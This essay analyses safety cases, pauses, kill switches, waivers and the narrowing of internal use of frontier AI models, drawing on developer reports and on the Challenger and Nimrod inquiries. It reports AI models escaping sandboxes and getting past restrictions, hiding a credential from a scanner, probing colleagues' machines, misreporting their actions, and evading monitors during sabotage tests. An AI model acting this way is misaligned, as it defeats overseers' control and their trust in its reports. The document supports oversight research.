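The clearest overhead figure is still the roughly 20% that monitoring adds to the compute used for the inference it covers. Much of this extra compute is used to run models that check other models. Detectors that need little compute inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available.

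The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* pointed out that OpenAI did not disclose how much of its total compute it monitors. If the monitored work made up a quarter of OpenAI's inference, monitoring would add 5% to the total compute used for inference. The monitoring also continues after a pause ends, so the 20% does not measure what the company lost by pausing.

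How much OpenAI lost by stopping work is harder to establish. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, the company's CEO Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman acknowledged that the September pause hurt its competitive position. This is plausible, since OpenAI halted its most advanced training for 11 days. But they were arguing for common standards that would keep cautious developers from falling behind, which gave them a reason to emphasise the harm, and they do not seem to have quantified it.

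### Control Room

OpenAI responded to the failed shutdown in September with a central system for stopping research jobs. It announced the system on 9 November in *Control Room*. The company had already installed it across its research infrastructure, where it covers model training, evaluations and data processing.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how Control Room is used to stop a job. When a researcher starts a job, its code requests an identification number from Control Room. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends that number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission to run. To stop the job, a monitoring system or a member of staff sends Control Room a termination request, and the engine then refuses further requests under that number.

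The engine runs the check, so a stop does not depend on the job's own code working correctly. This matters in a research organisation, where many teams write that code and change it often. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the system temporarily stores recent permissions to handle the volume of requests, so a cancelled permission can remain valid for a few more seconds. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

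If Control Room stops working, the engines reject every request until it recovers. The Insider, a Russian news site, reported that this protection already covered frontier research and would extend to other research within days. OpenAI also checks continuously for models running outside the system.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* noted that the 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives the order to stop. In September, part of the delay came from confusion over whether to stop. Under the August targets, the monitoring system has 30 minutes to issue an alert after it detects something, and staff have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. A stop that waits for people could therefore take about an hour even if everyone meets the targets. According to The Insider, the monitor can also send the stop order itself, which would be much faster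 but would probably interrupt more harmless work.

Control Room might also stop a job without ending a program the model had already launched, which could keep running without new output from the model. CIOL added that OpenAI had published no independent test results for the system, and no figures on how often it stops jobs or how many of those stops follow false alerts.

Raj also reported that OpenAI connects Control Room to safety cases by requiring every research job in which a model acts as an agent to have a link to an approved safety case. In principle, a job should therefore not run if its safety case is not approved. If OpenAI withdrew its approval of a case, it could also use the identification numbers to stop every job that relied on that case.

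The descriptions of Control Room do not specify who approves a safety case under the rule, how strong the case has to be, or whether the software automatically rejects a job that lacks one. A single broad case might cover hundreds of jobs, and its approval would then reveal little about any particular job. The rule covers research infrastructure, so it might not have applied to the coding agent once the 400 engineers were using it for everyday work.

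### Anthropic's pauses and its six-week delay

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, Anthropic reported that it had also halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. An RL environment is a setting in which a model practises tasks with the tools they require. A developer can switch off the riskiest environments and continue training in the others, so this kind of pause can be much narrower than stopping all RL training. A month before that report, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency.

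Anthropic separately delayed the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks. According to Infocom, Anthropic told TechCrunch that it made this decision independently of any safety incidents. OpenAI does not mention pre-training in its descriptions of its own pauses. If Anthropic's explanation is accurate, the delay also shows that a developer will sometimes hold back a model without being forced to by an incident.

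Infocom did not report the reason for the delay. Anthropic might have lacked a convincing safety argument for the next models, or it might have wanted to slow down for broader reasons. Without more information, the delay cannot count as an example of a failed safety case.

### Whether any developer has declared a safety case inadequate

No developer appears to have announced that it wrote a safety case for internal use, found it inadequate and stopped the use for that reason. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes withdrawing a long-running model from staff, but the company did this after observing failures that its evaluations had missed. It later restored limited access.

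Most of these pauses are consistent with the weaker rule that a developer may use a model until something shows it is unsafe. A safety-case rule would have required a convincing argument, before the July evaluation started, that its agents would be contained. A careful reviewer might have found the weakness beforehand, but it is impossible to know, since OpenAI had believed its environments were secure.

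The Astra pause comes closest to the stricter rule. OpenAI acted because it could not rule out a dangerous capability, without waiting for Astra to cause an incident. It kept individual workloads stopped until they met a standard, but that standard consisted mainly of security controls and monitoring. A team could meet it by moving its work to a better-protected environment, without having to argue that the remaining risk was low enough.

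Safety cases may also have failed without anyone outside the companies knowing. If OpenAI's reviewers reject a case before a research job starts, there is no incident to report and nothing running to pause. The requirement is also recent, so there has been little time for a public example to emerge.

Outside assessors could change this. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes one such agreement. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will spend four months examining claims about OpenAI's models, including that the models have not tried to subvert safeguards during internal use and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind any such attempt. OpenAI said the outside assessments complement its safety cases. Apollo plans to publish its conclusions, along with any questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential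 information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

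## Can internal use be narrowed until a convincing argument is possible?

A developer that cannot show a model is safe for all its staff to use may still be able to show that it is safe for some of them to use for certain kinds of work. Limiting who uses the model, for what and with what access narrows the claim the developer has to support. OpenAI did something similar in August, when it let Astra run only in environments that met its stricter security requirements.

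Narrowing works because a safety case covers only a stated use. Buhl and colleagues count giving a system to certain users or applying it to certain tasks as deployment, so a model can have an adequate case for one use but not another.

Suppose the company cannot show that its coding agent is safe for 400 engineers who work on training code. It could give the agent to 20 engineers who build an internal website, on computers with no connection to the training systems. It would then have to show that the agent cannot reach the training code, which its security staff can test directly. It would not have to estimate how likely the agent is to attempt sabotage.

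### What a developer can limit

There are at least eight things the company could restrict, and each restriction leaves some way for harm to occur.

| What to limit | Example for the coding agent | How harm could still occur |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 20 trained engineers instead of 400 | Those 20 may have wider access than most staff |
| Tasks | Website code only | Other systems may reuse the website code |
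| Tools | The agent suggests commands but cannot run them | An engineer runs a harmful suggestion |
| Network access | No internet connection | The agent damages systems inside the company |
| Permissions | It can read selected files and change none | A file contains a password |
| Length of runs | Every session ends after 30 minutes | The agent leaves notes for its next session |
| Volume | 20,000 sessions a month instead of 1,000,000 | One session is enough |
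| AI research | No work on training or testing other models | Staff use its code in research later |

A list of approved users may not restrict access enough. Stix and colleagues point out that other AI systems can also have privileged access to an internal model, so the company has to control which programs, as well as which people, can call the agent. They recommend tiers of access based on need and possibly on security clearance. Limits on access within an organisation also recur in the other industries they reviewed, including work with dangerous biological agents and new chemicals.

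How the company enforces a limit also matters. If it only tells the agent to stay off the internet, it is relying on the agent to obey, and it may have been unable to show that the agent would. Disconnecting the computer removes that dependence, provided the agent cannot find another way to get online.

### OpenAI's long-horizon model

In July, OpenAI described in some detail the long-running model that it had withdrawn from staff and later restored. This general-purpose model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry.

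Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction. This model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox. In one internal evaluation, its instructions were to post its results only on Slack, but the public project it was working on asked for results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way around the sandbox, then followed the project's instructions. In another case, it disguised a credential so that a security scanner would not recognise it, and told the user why.

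OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured this behaviour. Many safety controls examine one action at a time, but a long-running model can take a series of steps that each look acceptable and together produce a result nobody would have approved. OpenAI said that limited, monitored use let it identify the problems and pause access before more staff had the model.

Despite the limits, some effects reached outside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the model's public submission, but other participants in the project had already seen it, and several later record-setting entries built on it. Little harm resulted because the submission was a technique for training a small model in fewer steps. If it had contained a stolen password or a secret, closing it would not have undone the leak.

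OpenAI then stopped internal use of the model and made four changes:

- It turned the failures it had seen into new evaluations.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions, because it had found that its models got worse at this as sessions went on.
- It built a monitor that examines the whole session and can pause it. The user then decides whether the alarm was false and the work can continue.
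- It made it easier for users to inspect long sessions and see when the monitor had stepped in.

To test the new monitoring, OpenAI replayed a small set of the internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access. By 20 July, when OpenAI published its account, the model had been back in use for several weeks and the company had observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

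### How much the replays could show

Replaying real tasks made sense, since the original evaluations had failed partly because they did not resemble long-running work. OpenAI also restored only limited access, which required less evidence than restoring access for the whole company would have.

The public evidence was still thin. OpenAI did not report the number of replays or the detection rate, so "considerably more" could describe an improvement from 20% to 50% or from 60% to 99%. The replays covered only failures that OpenAI had already noticed, so they were a poor test of whether the monitor would catch new kinds. The model also did not always repeat its earlier behaviour, because its output is partly random and OpenAI could not rebuild every environment exactly. In a replay where nothing went wrong, the model may not have reached the situation that led to the original failure.

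The judgment about severity is also debatable. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have ended every program it had permission to end on that machine, but it timed out. In another, the model explored other running machines without good reason and tried and failed to enter some that belonged to other employees. These acts did little damage partly because of luck and other barriers. A safety case has to cover what such an act could do with the access the model will have, so a miss that is minor in limited use could be severe after that use expands.

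No serious failure was detected in the weeks after the model's return, which is useful evidence as long as the monitoring would have caught one. That evidence also covers only staff use. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that same month during a research evaluation, where the limits on staff use offered no protection.

By September, OpenAI had a much larger test. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, the company's coding tool. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had also added an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. The simulation is better evidence about ordinary staff work than a small set of replays, but it compares Astra with an older model, and half of Sol's rate could still be too high for the access Astra has.

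### What narrowing does to the numbers

Suppose staff run 1,000,000 sessions of the coding agent a month, and each session has a 1 in 100,000 chance of including a serious unauthorised act. The company should expect ten such acts a month. If it allows only 20,000 sessions, it should expect 0.2. If a monitor also stops 90% of the acts in time, the expected number that it fails to stop is 0.02 a month, or about one every four years.

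This calculation assumes that the remaining sessions are as risky as the average. But the company might keep the long, unsupervised ones because they are the most valuable. If 1 in 1,000 of those includes a serious act, the company should expect 20 acts a month before monitoring and two after it, so narrowing use has reduced the risk by much less than it has reduced the number of sessions.

It also matters whether the failures have a common cause. Suppose the agent normally behaves well, but each month there is a 1% chance that a faulty update makes it commit a serious act in 1 in 1,000 sessions. The average rate is still 1 in 100,000, so the expected number of acts is unchanged, but the chance of at least one act is much lower.

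| Monthly use | Expected acts, either way | Chance of at least one, if failures are independent | Chance of at least one, if a faulty update causes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 sessions, no monitor | 10 | Almost 100% | 1% |
| 20,000 sessions, monitor stops 90% | 0.02 | 2% | 0.9% |

If failures are independent, narrowing use cuts the chance of at least one act from near-certainty to 2%. If they come from a faulty update, narrowing hardly changes that chance, because even 20,000 sessions give the faulty agent plenty of opportunities, but it reduces the number of acts in a bad month from about 1,000 to about two. That reduction helps a lot if the damage adds up gradually, as it would with deleted files, but only a little if a single act can do the damage, as when the agent copies itself out of the company's control.

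Copies of one model have the same training and often the same instructions, so a safety case should not assume that they fail independently. In the Hugging Face incident, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the same break-in, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*.

The monitor can fail for the same reason as the agent. If the faulty update also made the agent better at hiding its actions, the monitor might miss all 20 acts in the bad month instead of two. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. These results came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, and Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break restrictions overall. Still, a 90% detection rate measured on clumsy misbehaviour may not apply to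 a model that is trying to hide its actions.

Even the favourable figure of 0.02 serious acts a month might not be low enough to support the claim in the coding agent's safety case that the chance of sabotage or escape over six months was below 1 in 10,000. At that rate, the expected number of serious acts over six months is 0.12, so the company would also have to show that fewer than about 1 in 1,200 such acts leads to sabotage of the training code or to the model's escape.

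### What narrowing leaves unsolved

Thieves can steal a model even if only 20 people use it. Narrowing internal use may reduce this risk a little if fewer people and machines can reach the model's files, but the company needs separate security for the files. OpenAI's measures for Astra included encrypting its checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. A safety case for narrow use that left out theft would cover only part of the risk.

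A pilot can also grow without anyone making a new safety argument. The 20 engineers find the agent useful, a neighbouring team asks for it, and a manager adds ten people at a time. No single addition looks important enough to need a new safety case, and OpenAI's framework gives no figure for when internal use becomes large-scale. By the end of the year, the company might have its original 400 users under a safety case that covers only 20.

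A successful pilot supports expansion less than it seems to. If 20,000 sessions pass without a serious act, and the monitor would have caught one, the company can be 95% confident only that serious acts occur in fewer than about 1 in 6,700 sessions. At a million sessions a month, that rate would produce about 150 serious acts a month. To show that the rate was below 1 in 100,000, the pilot would need about 300,000 clean sessions, which would take 15 months at 20,000 sessions a month. Narrowing use therefore slows the collection of evidence for wider use, so the company would have to rely on other evidence, such as tests that deliberately provoke misbehaviour.

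The company can make it harder for internal use to grow unnoticed by writing the permitted users, tasks and volume into the safety case and having its access system refuse anything beyond them. Stix and colleagues propose a dedicated team to supervise internal deployment and a board to oversee it. Changes to safeguards need the same attention as changes to the number of users. After restoring the long-horizon model, OpenAI kept adjusting its deliberately conservative safeguards to interrupt staff less often. It said these adjustments did not weaken the safeguards, but a strict safety case would need separate evidence for that claim.

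The harder problem is that useful work may need the access the company has removed. OpenAI's staff used GPT-6 Astra for weeks before its release, and OpenAI has described some of what they did. One group used it to turn three hours of video footage into a promotional film. An agent could do that under tight restrictions, with the footage and some editing software. Engineers also used Astra to find a memory problem that was slowing Codex in a test environment, and each turn then took about one twenty-fifth as long. For that kind of work, an agent would probably need to inspect and run parts of the company's own systems.

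A developer would lose the most by narrowing internal use in AI research. Stix and colleagues describe AI researchers as the scarcest and most valuable labour in these companies, which gives the companies a strong reason to automate their work. But an agent doing this work could tamper with training code or the next model. A company could let the agent work on a copy of the code and have people transfer its changes after review, but review takes time and reviewers could miss subtle sabotage. Keeping the agent out of research altogether would make a safety case much easier to build, but it would also make the agent much less valuable.

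### Keeping a model from customers but not from staff

A developer can also narrow a model's use by cancelling its release. On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, it also used outside tools and services without asking permission.

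The model was better than GPT-6 Astra in other ways. Digital Trends reported that it wrote better, handled complex jobs by itself and was less prone to "laziness". Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between respecting boundaries and continuing to work when a task gets hard. OpenAI treated the decision as separate from its September training halt. It planned to look for the cause of the problems and reuse the base model for later versions of GPT-6, with RL that rewards the correct behaviour.

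OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed whether its staff kept using GPT-6.1 Astra. The September pause was still in force when OpenAI announced the decision, so staff may have been unable to use the model with tools for a few days anyway. According to Rai, Jain said that OpenAI holds models it releases to users to a particularly high standard. This suggests that a model could fail the test for release but pass the test for internal use.

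There can be good reasons for applying different standards to release and internal use. Customers far outnumber staff, some want to misuse the model, and they are harder to warn about its faults than the company's own engineers. But GPT-6.1 Astra's reported faults would matter inside OpenAI too, where staff can give a model wide access and rely on its account of what it has done. A developer that cancels a release because a model oversteps its authority needs a separate argument for letting that model work on the developer's own systems.

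*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, argues against delaying a release unless the developer also slows development and internal use. Its main concern is that an AI system, or a small group of people who control one, could take power. In its scenario, a company uses a misaligned model to automate its research, and that model shapes the goals of its successor. A safety test before the successor's release would come too late, because by then the system may be able to appear safe in tests, and competition would create strong pressure to release it.

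The author also thinks that delaying a model's release has downsides. During the delay, very few people have access to the strongest models, society has less time to understand what AI can do, and outside safety researchers cannot study those models or use them in their work. In the author's view, giving a model to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, leaves most of these problems in place. The author tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released that model soon after training it.

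The essay discusses several substantial replies. The author accepts that withholding the first models that could help someone cause a catastrophe probably reduces the risk in the short term. Releasing a model also lets competitors use it in their own AI research or train their models on its output, which could speed up the whole field. The author considers this plausibly the biggest drawback of release, though developers may be able to block some of these uses. Delaying releases might also prepare a company to delay internal use later. The author thinks this is very possible but wants people who hold this view to acknowledge it, at least to themselves.

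The essay's argument is most persuasive for models that do a large share of a company's AI research. A model that staff mainly use to edit videos does not get to shape a dangerous successor, even if it is kept from the public. The author would have companies release models that can nearly automate AI research to the public before using them for research internally, which reverses the usual order. A developer worried about misuse could reasonably refuse. It could still follow the essay's related suggestion to try the model in lower-stakes work before using it for AI research, which would narrow its internal use.

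Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use on 17 November, only seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Later gaps could be longer. Exame also relayed an Axios report in which employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said that some of their unreleased models had become harder to control and might never reach the public. The options under discussion included keeping future frontier models inside the companies and stopping the training of more advanced ones, but neither company had announced either step for its next generation.

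Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system inside the company does not eliminate the risks. It also said it had delayed a stage of pre-training to strengthen safety, presumably the six-week delay it had described to TechCrunch. Delaying training is closer to what the essay recommends than shelving a finished model, because it also delays staff use of the next model.

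## Can leaders approve internal use without an adequate argument?

OpenAI and Anthropic both leave the final decision to senior leaders, so those leaders can approve internal use even when the argument for it is weak. They can do so openly by granting a waiver, in which they acknowledge that the company has not met the requirement, leave the requirement in place and accept the risk on this occasion. They can also declare the weak argument adequate, in which case staff still get the model but there is no record that something was missing.

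Suppose the sabotage exercises show that the coding agent is more likely to succeed if it attempts serious harm, and the team raises its estimate of that chance from 1 in 200 to 1 in 40. The team still estimates a 1 in 100 chance that the agent makes an attempt. The chance that it attempts serious harm and succeeds is then 1 in 4,000, two and a half times the limit of 1 in 10,000.

An executive who grants a waiver records the estimated risk of 1 in 4,000 and signs for it. The team could instead get the case to pass by revising its first estimate. It might reason that the agent behaved well in the pilot, so the chance of an attempt is perhaps 1 in 300, which brings the overall risk to 1 in 12,000 and meets the limit. Nobody has to lie, because the first estimate was always a matter of judgment, but the file now contains an adequate safety case and no exception for anyone to question.

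The lower estimate might be correct. But the team already had the pilot's results when it made the first estimate, and lowered the estimate only after learning that the original would fail. A reviewer could notice this only if the company kept the earlier draft.

### How company rules leave room for both

If OpenAI's CEO overruled the Safety Advisory Group, staff could find out. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to documenting the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of its recommendation. The framework does not require leaders to record why they disagreed. OpenAI does promise to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but it is unclear whether a purely internal deployment would count.

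Overruling the group would be fairly close to an open waiver. A weak approval could also happen earlier, in the group's own assessment, because the group considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge lowering its safeguards because of a competitor. But the group could reach much the same result without any acknowledgement by giving enough weight to a competitor's poorly protected model in its ordinary assessment. OpenAI may not intend this, but the framework does not clearly prevent it.

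Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) gave the final decision to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They had to share their decision, the supporting report and any criticism of it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, but they did not need either body's approval. If the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic would follow the judgment of one of the two and try to clarify the wording in the next update. Like OpenAI's framework, the policy gave no figure for acceptable risk.

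Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has fewer fixed requirements to waive. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer still judge whether a risk assessment is adequate. One provision works somewhat like a waiver. It lets Anthropic go ahead even if it concludes that AI is creating a high level of risk across the industry, on the grounds that its own models add little to the risk from everyone else's. If that reasoning plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the risk report. The report must also compare Anthropic with its competitors and describe what the company did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

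This makes an uncomfortable decision visible. It also gives the two executives a reason to present the comparison with competitors as a minor part of their case, because they can then approve the report themselves.

The 2026 policy also covers safeguards that lapse after approval. Anthropic must track noteworthy departures from the safeguards it described in a risk report and disclose them, usually in the next report. Reports come out every three to six months, so outsiders may not learn of a lapse until months after it began. Anthropic expects itself to make a "strong attempt" to keep lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk, but it does not set this expectation for temporary changes.

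About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to review whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Both the 2025 and 2026 versions of the policy limit this review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it might miss an approval based on a poor argument if the argument reached the right people at the right time.

In October 2024, Anthropic voluntarily disclosed several shortfalls from the policy's first year, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). The original policy called for tests that would give warning well before a model became dangerous, with a margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in computing power. In one area, Anthropic had not explicitly designed its tests to establish that margin and had relied instead on observations and rough predictions. It judged the risk to be minimal, which was plausible for the models of the time, but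 it had accepted weaker evidence than the policy described and told the public afterwards. A waiver would have recorded the decision before the company relied on it.

### Emergency exceptions

The first version of the policy (Anthropic, 2023) contained an emergency exception. It said Anthropic could "envisage a substantial loosening of these restrictions" if, for example, a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help defend against it. The company would act only in consultation with government authorities and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

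A competitor that was merely moving faster would not meet these conditions, and the same policy stated that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous too. But Anthropic could consult a government without getting its permission, and it did not specify which government it would consult. It also set no time limit and did not explain how the restrictions would return.

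The exception appears among the rules for updating the policy, and updates required the board's approval after consultation with the Trust. Technically, Anthropic would have changed its rules for the emergency instead of waiving them once. With no end date, a temporary change could easily become permanent.

Under the 2025 version, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and this posed a serious risk to the world. The rationale was that Anthropic would be adding only a little to the danger. If it lowered its requirements, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to regulate. The 2026 version has no emergency exception.

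OpenAI's framework has an emergency procedure, but it speeds up decisions without suspending any requirement. If a severe risk develops quickly, the Safety Advisory Group can review it on a fast track. An exception clause restrains leaders only if they would otherwise have to stop, and OpenAI's leaders hardly need one because they can accept residual risk at any time.

### Anthropic's affirmative case

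No developer has come closer to facing this choice than Anthropic did in early 2026, under its 2025 policy. A model would reach the policy's AI R&D-4 threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have to write an affirmative case, a document that identified the most pressing risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. The evidence would cover the model's abilities, its alignment, and safeguards such as monitoring. Anthropic said the main danger at this threshold was sabotage by AI systems inside the company, so the affirmative case would have been very similar to a safety case for internal use.

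The policy required Anthropic to show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold. If Anthropic could not, it would "act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold. For a while, Anthropic could meet this requirement simply by showing that the model could not complete a wide range of programming tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, because such a model could not replace a researcher either. Once models could do those tasks, Anthropic needed other evidence.

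By 10 February 2026, that evidence had become thin. Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, but added that ruling out the threshold with confidence was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. According to the system card, the model had reached the ceiling of most of the automated tests. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

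Whether Anthropic now owed an affirmative case depends on how strictly one reads the policy. On a strict reading, a company that has to rely on the opinions of 16 of its staff has not shown that its model is sufficiently far below the threshold, so it should act as though the model has crossed it. On Anthropic's reading, it had still ruled out that the model had crossed the threshold, though less clearly than before. The policy left that judgment to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

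When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on the same day as its announcement about the threshold. It said it did not want to rely solely on its subjective assessments.

Anthropic had already tried the format in October 2025, in a pilot report on an older model, Claude Opus 4. It argued that the model probably had no consistent dangerous goals and probably could not carry out complex sabotage unnoticed, and that monitoring and other safeguards further limited what the model could do. It concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. METR reviewed the pilot and agreed with this conclusion, but had reservations about some of the reasoning. In its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic also rated the risk as very low but not negligible.

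METR's response shows why a correct conclusion may not be enough for a safety case. If a safety case were required, a flawed argument would fail or need repair even if the reviewer expected no harm. With a sabotage risk report, METR could record its reservations and Anthropic could keep using the model internally.

The reports covered much of what an affirmative case would have. By its own reading of the policy, Anthropic did more than was required. But because it had not declared the threshold crossed, the policy set no consequences for an unconvincing report, such as requiring an executive to decide whether to stop or someone to sign a waiver.

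On 24 February, two weeks after publishing the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic replaced the policy. Staff received the early version of Claude Mythos Preview the same day, so the old requirement never applied to that model's internal use. The dates alone do not show that Anthropic timed one to suit the other, and a comprehensive rewrite presumably took months. But nobody outside the company can know what its leaders would have done if an affirmative case had failed.

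### The Space Shuttle's booster seals

Older industries have faced the choice more openly. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) found that hot gas had escaped past the rubber rings meant to seal a joint in the right-hand booster rocket.

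After a flight in April 1985, engineers found that the main ring in another booster joint had failed to seal and that hot gas had damaged the backup ring. NASA responded with a launch constraint, which it used for problems serious enough to justify not launching. The manager of the booster project then waived it for the next six flights and for *Challenger*'s last.

These were true waivers, because the constraint stayed in force and NASA recorded each exception. But the senior officials who approved the final launch did not know about the constraint or the six earlier waivers. The commission found that NASA had no system requiring every level of management to consider such constraints and waivers.

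The commission also concluded that NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had accepted a growing risk apparently because they "got away with it last time". Six safe flights are weak evidence of safety, because even with a 39% chance of disaster on each flight, all six would have gone well about one time in 20.

Something like a weak approval also happened the night before the launch. Thiokol's engineers argued against launching because cold weather might stop the rings from sealing, and the company at first recommended waiting. After NASA officials challenged the recommendation, Thiokol's managers met separately, overruled their engineers and sent NASA a signed recommendation to launch. The officials with the final say did not learn of the dispute, and the paperwork showed that Thiokol supported the launch.

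### The Nimrod safety case

The whole safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, was a weak approval. A Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The official inquiry, Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe. The design flaw was decades old.

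Between 2001 and 2005, the manufacturer BAE Systems drew up a safety case for the Nimrod with the Ministry of Defence, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave considered this the best opportunity to find the flaw. But the people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for about 30 years, and they treated the work as a paperwork exercise. When BAE Systems presented its results, it had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, and it did not make this clear to its customer. QinetiQ supported the work without properly reading the main reports.

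The safety case gave the impression that the contractor had dealt with the risk of a fire, so nobody at the Ministry had to knowingly accept that risk. A waiver for the open hazards would have required someone to list them first.

Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", partly to stop authors from starting with the conclusion that a system is safe. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence later reviewed and rejected the idea. They also criticise an influential paper on AI safety for suggesting that developers write a risk case alongside a safety case, since Haddon-Cave meant the risk case to replace the safety case. Having a second person argue that the system is dangerous still seems useful, and OpenAI's September guidelines require something similar in the form of a dissent report.

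### What carries over to AI

With the shuttle and the Nimrod, as with internal AI use, the organisation that wanted to use the system also decided whether the risk was acceptable. An AI developer could easily make the assumption behind the Nimrod safety case too. If its previous models caused no disaster, it may write its next safety case to confirm what everyone already believes. It would have less excuse than the Nimrod's engineers, who had 30 years of experience with the same aircraft, because it may have only weeks of experience with a model before a more capable one replaces it.

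The shuttle hardware was easier to inspect than a model, though. NASA recovered the boosters after each flight and could see the burn marks on the rings. A model that avoids misbehaving whenever it suspects a test leaves no such evidence, so a developer may have less warning than NASA had. Somebody also had to waive the constraint again for each shuttle flight. An AI developer has no launches that require a new decision, so the 400 engineers could keep using the coding agent for a year after one approval.

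The possible harm also differs in scale. Feakins and colleagues explain that in ordinary engineering, a risk owner may go ahead when further safety measures would cost grossly more than the improvement was worth. They note that this assessment becomes difficult if there is even a negligible chance of an existential catastrophe, because the severity appears to be infinite. It is also hard to see why one company's executive should be allowed to accept such a risk for everyone else.

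Neither accident shows how often waivers go wrong. Inquiries investigate disasters, and few people study the waivers that did no harm.

### When a waiver makes sense

A waiver is easiest to justify in an emergency where stopping is also dangerous. Suppose attackers have broken into the company's network, and the coding agent could find the flaw they are using within hours, while finishing the safety case would take three weeks. Refusing to use the agent would avoid the risk it poses but leave the company exposed to an attack that is already causing damage. The same reasoning could apply to a power company or hospital that urgently needs help with a cyberattack.

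Rules can also be badly written. In its first year under the 2023 policy, Anthropic completed one set of evaluations three days late and said the extra time had produced better tests. A strict rule would have required the company to rush the tests or stop work, even though the delay probably made its models safer. A three-day waiver would have been better than either, and it would have shown Anthropic that the deadline needed attention.

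A company that allows no waivers may also end up with more weak approvals. If reviewers must either find the argument adequate or stop a valuable project, they will be under heavy pressure to find it adequate. When waivers are allowed, reviewers can report honestly that the argument fails and leave the decision to someone more senior.

But leaders who can grant waivers may come to rely on them, as NASA did. The people who declare an emergency are often the ones who want to use the model, and in a competitive industry almost any progress by a rival can look like an emergency. So a company should first check whether a narrower use would meet the requirement. For example, the company may not need a waiver if six security engineers can use the agent on an isolated copy of the affected system.

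If it does, the waiver for the coding agent should fit on a page. It would record that the sabotage exercises are unfinished and that the current estimate is 1 in 4,000, above the limit of 1 in 10,000. It would also give the reason waiting would be worse. One named executive would sign it, preferably someone whose project would not benefit. It would allow six engineers to use the agent for 72 hours without access to training code, with a person approving every command. The board would receive it the same day, along with any objections from the safety team, and the company would publish a summary once the attack was over.

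The access system should end the waiver automatically after 72 hours. Otherwise it will last until somebody remembers to cancel it. Any renewal should need new evidence and a more senior signature. The form should also show how many waivers came before, because an executive who considers only the coming month will overlook the cumulative risk. If each month of a renewed waiver carries a 1 in 500 chance of serious harm, the chance over a year is about 1 in 42.

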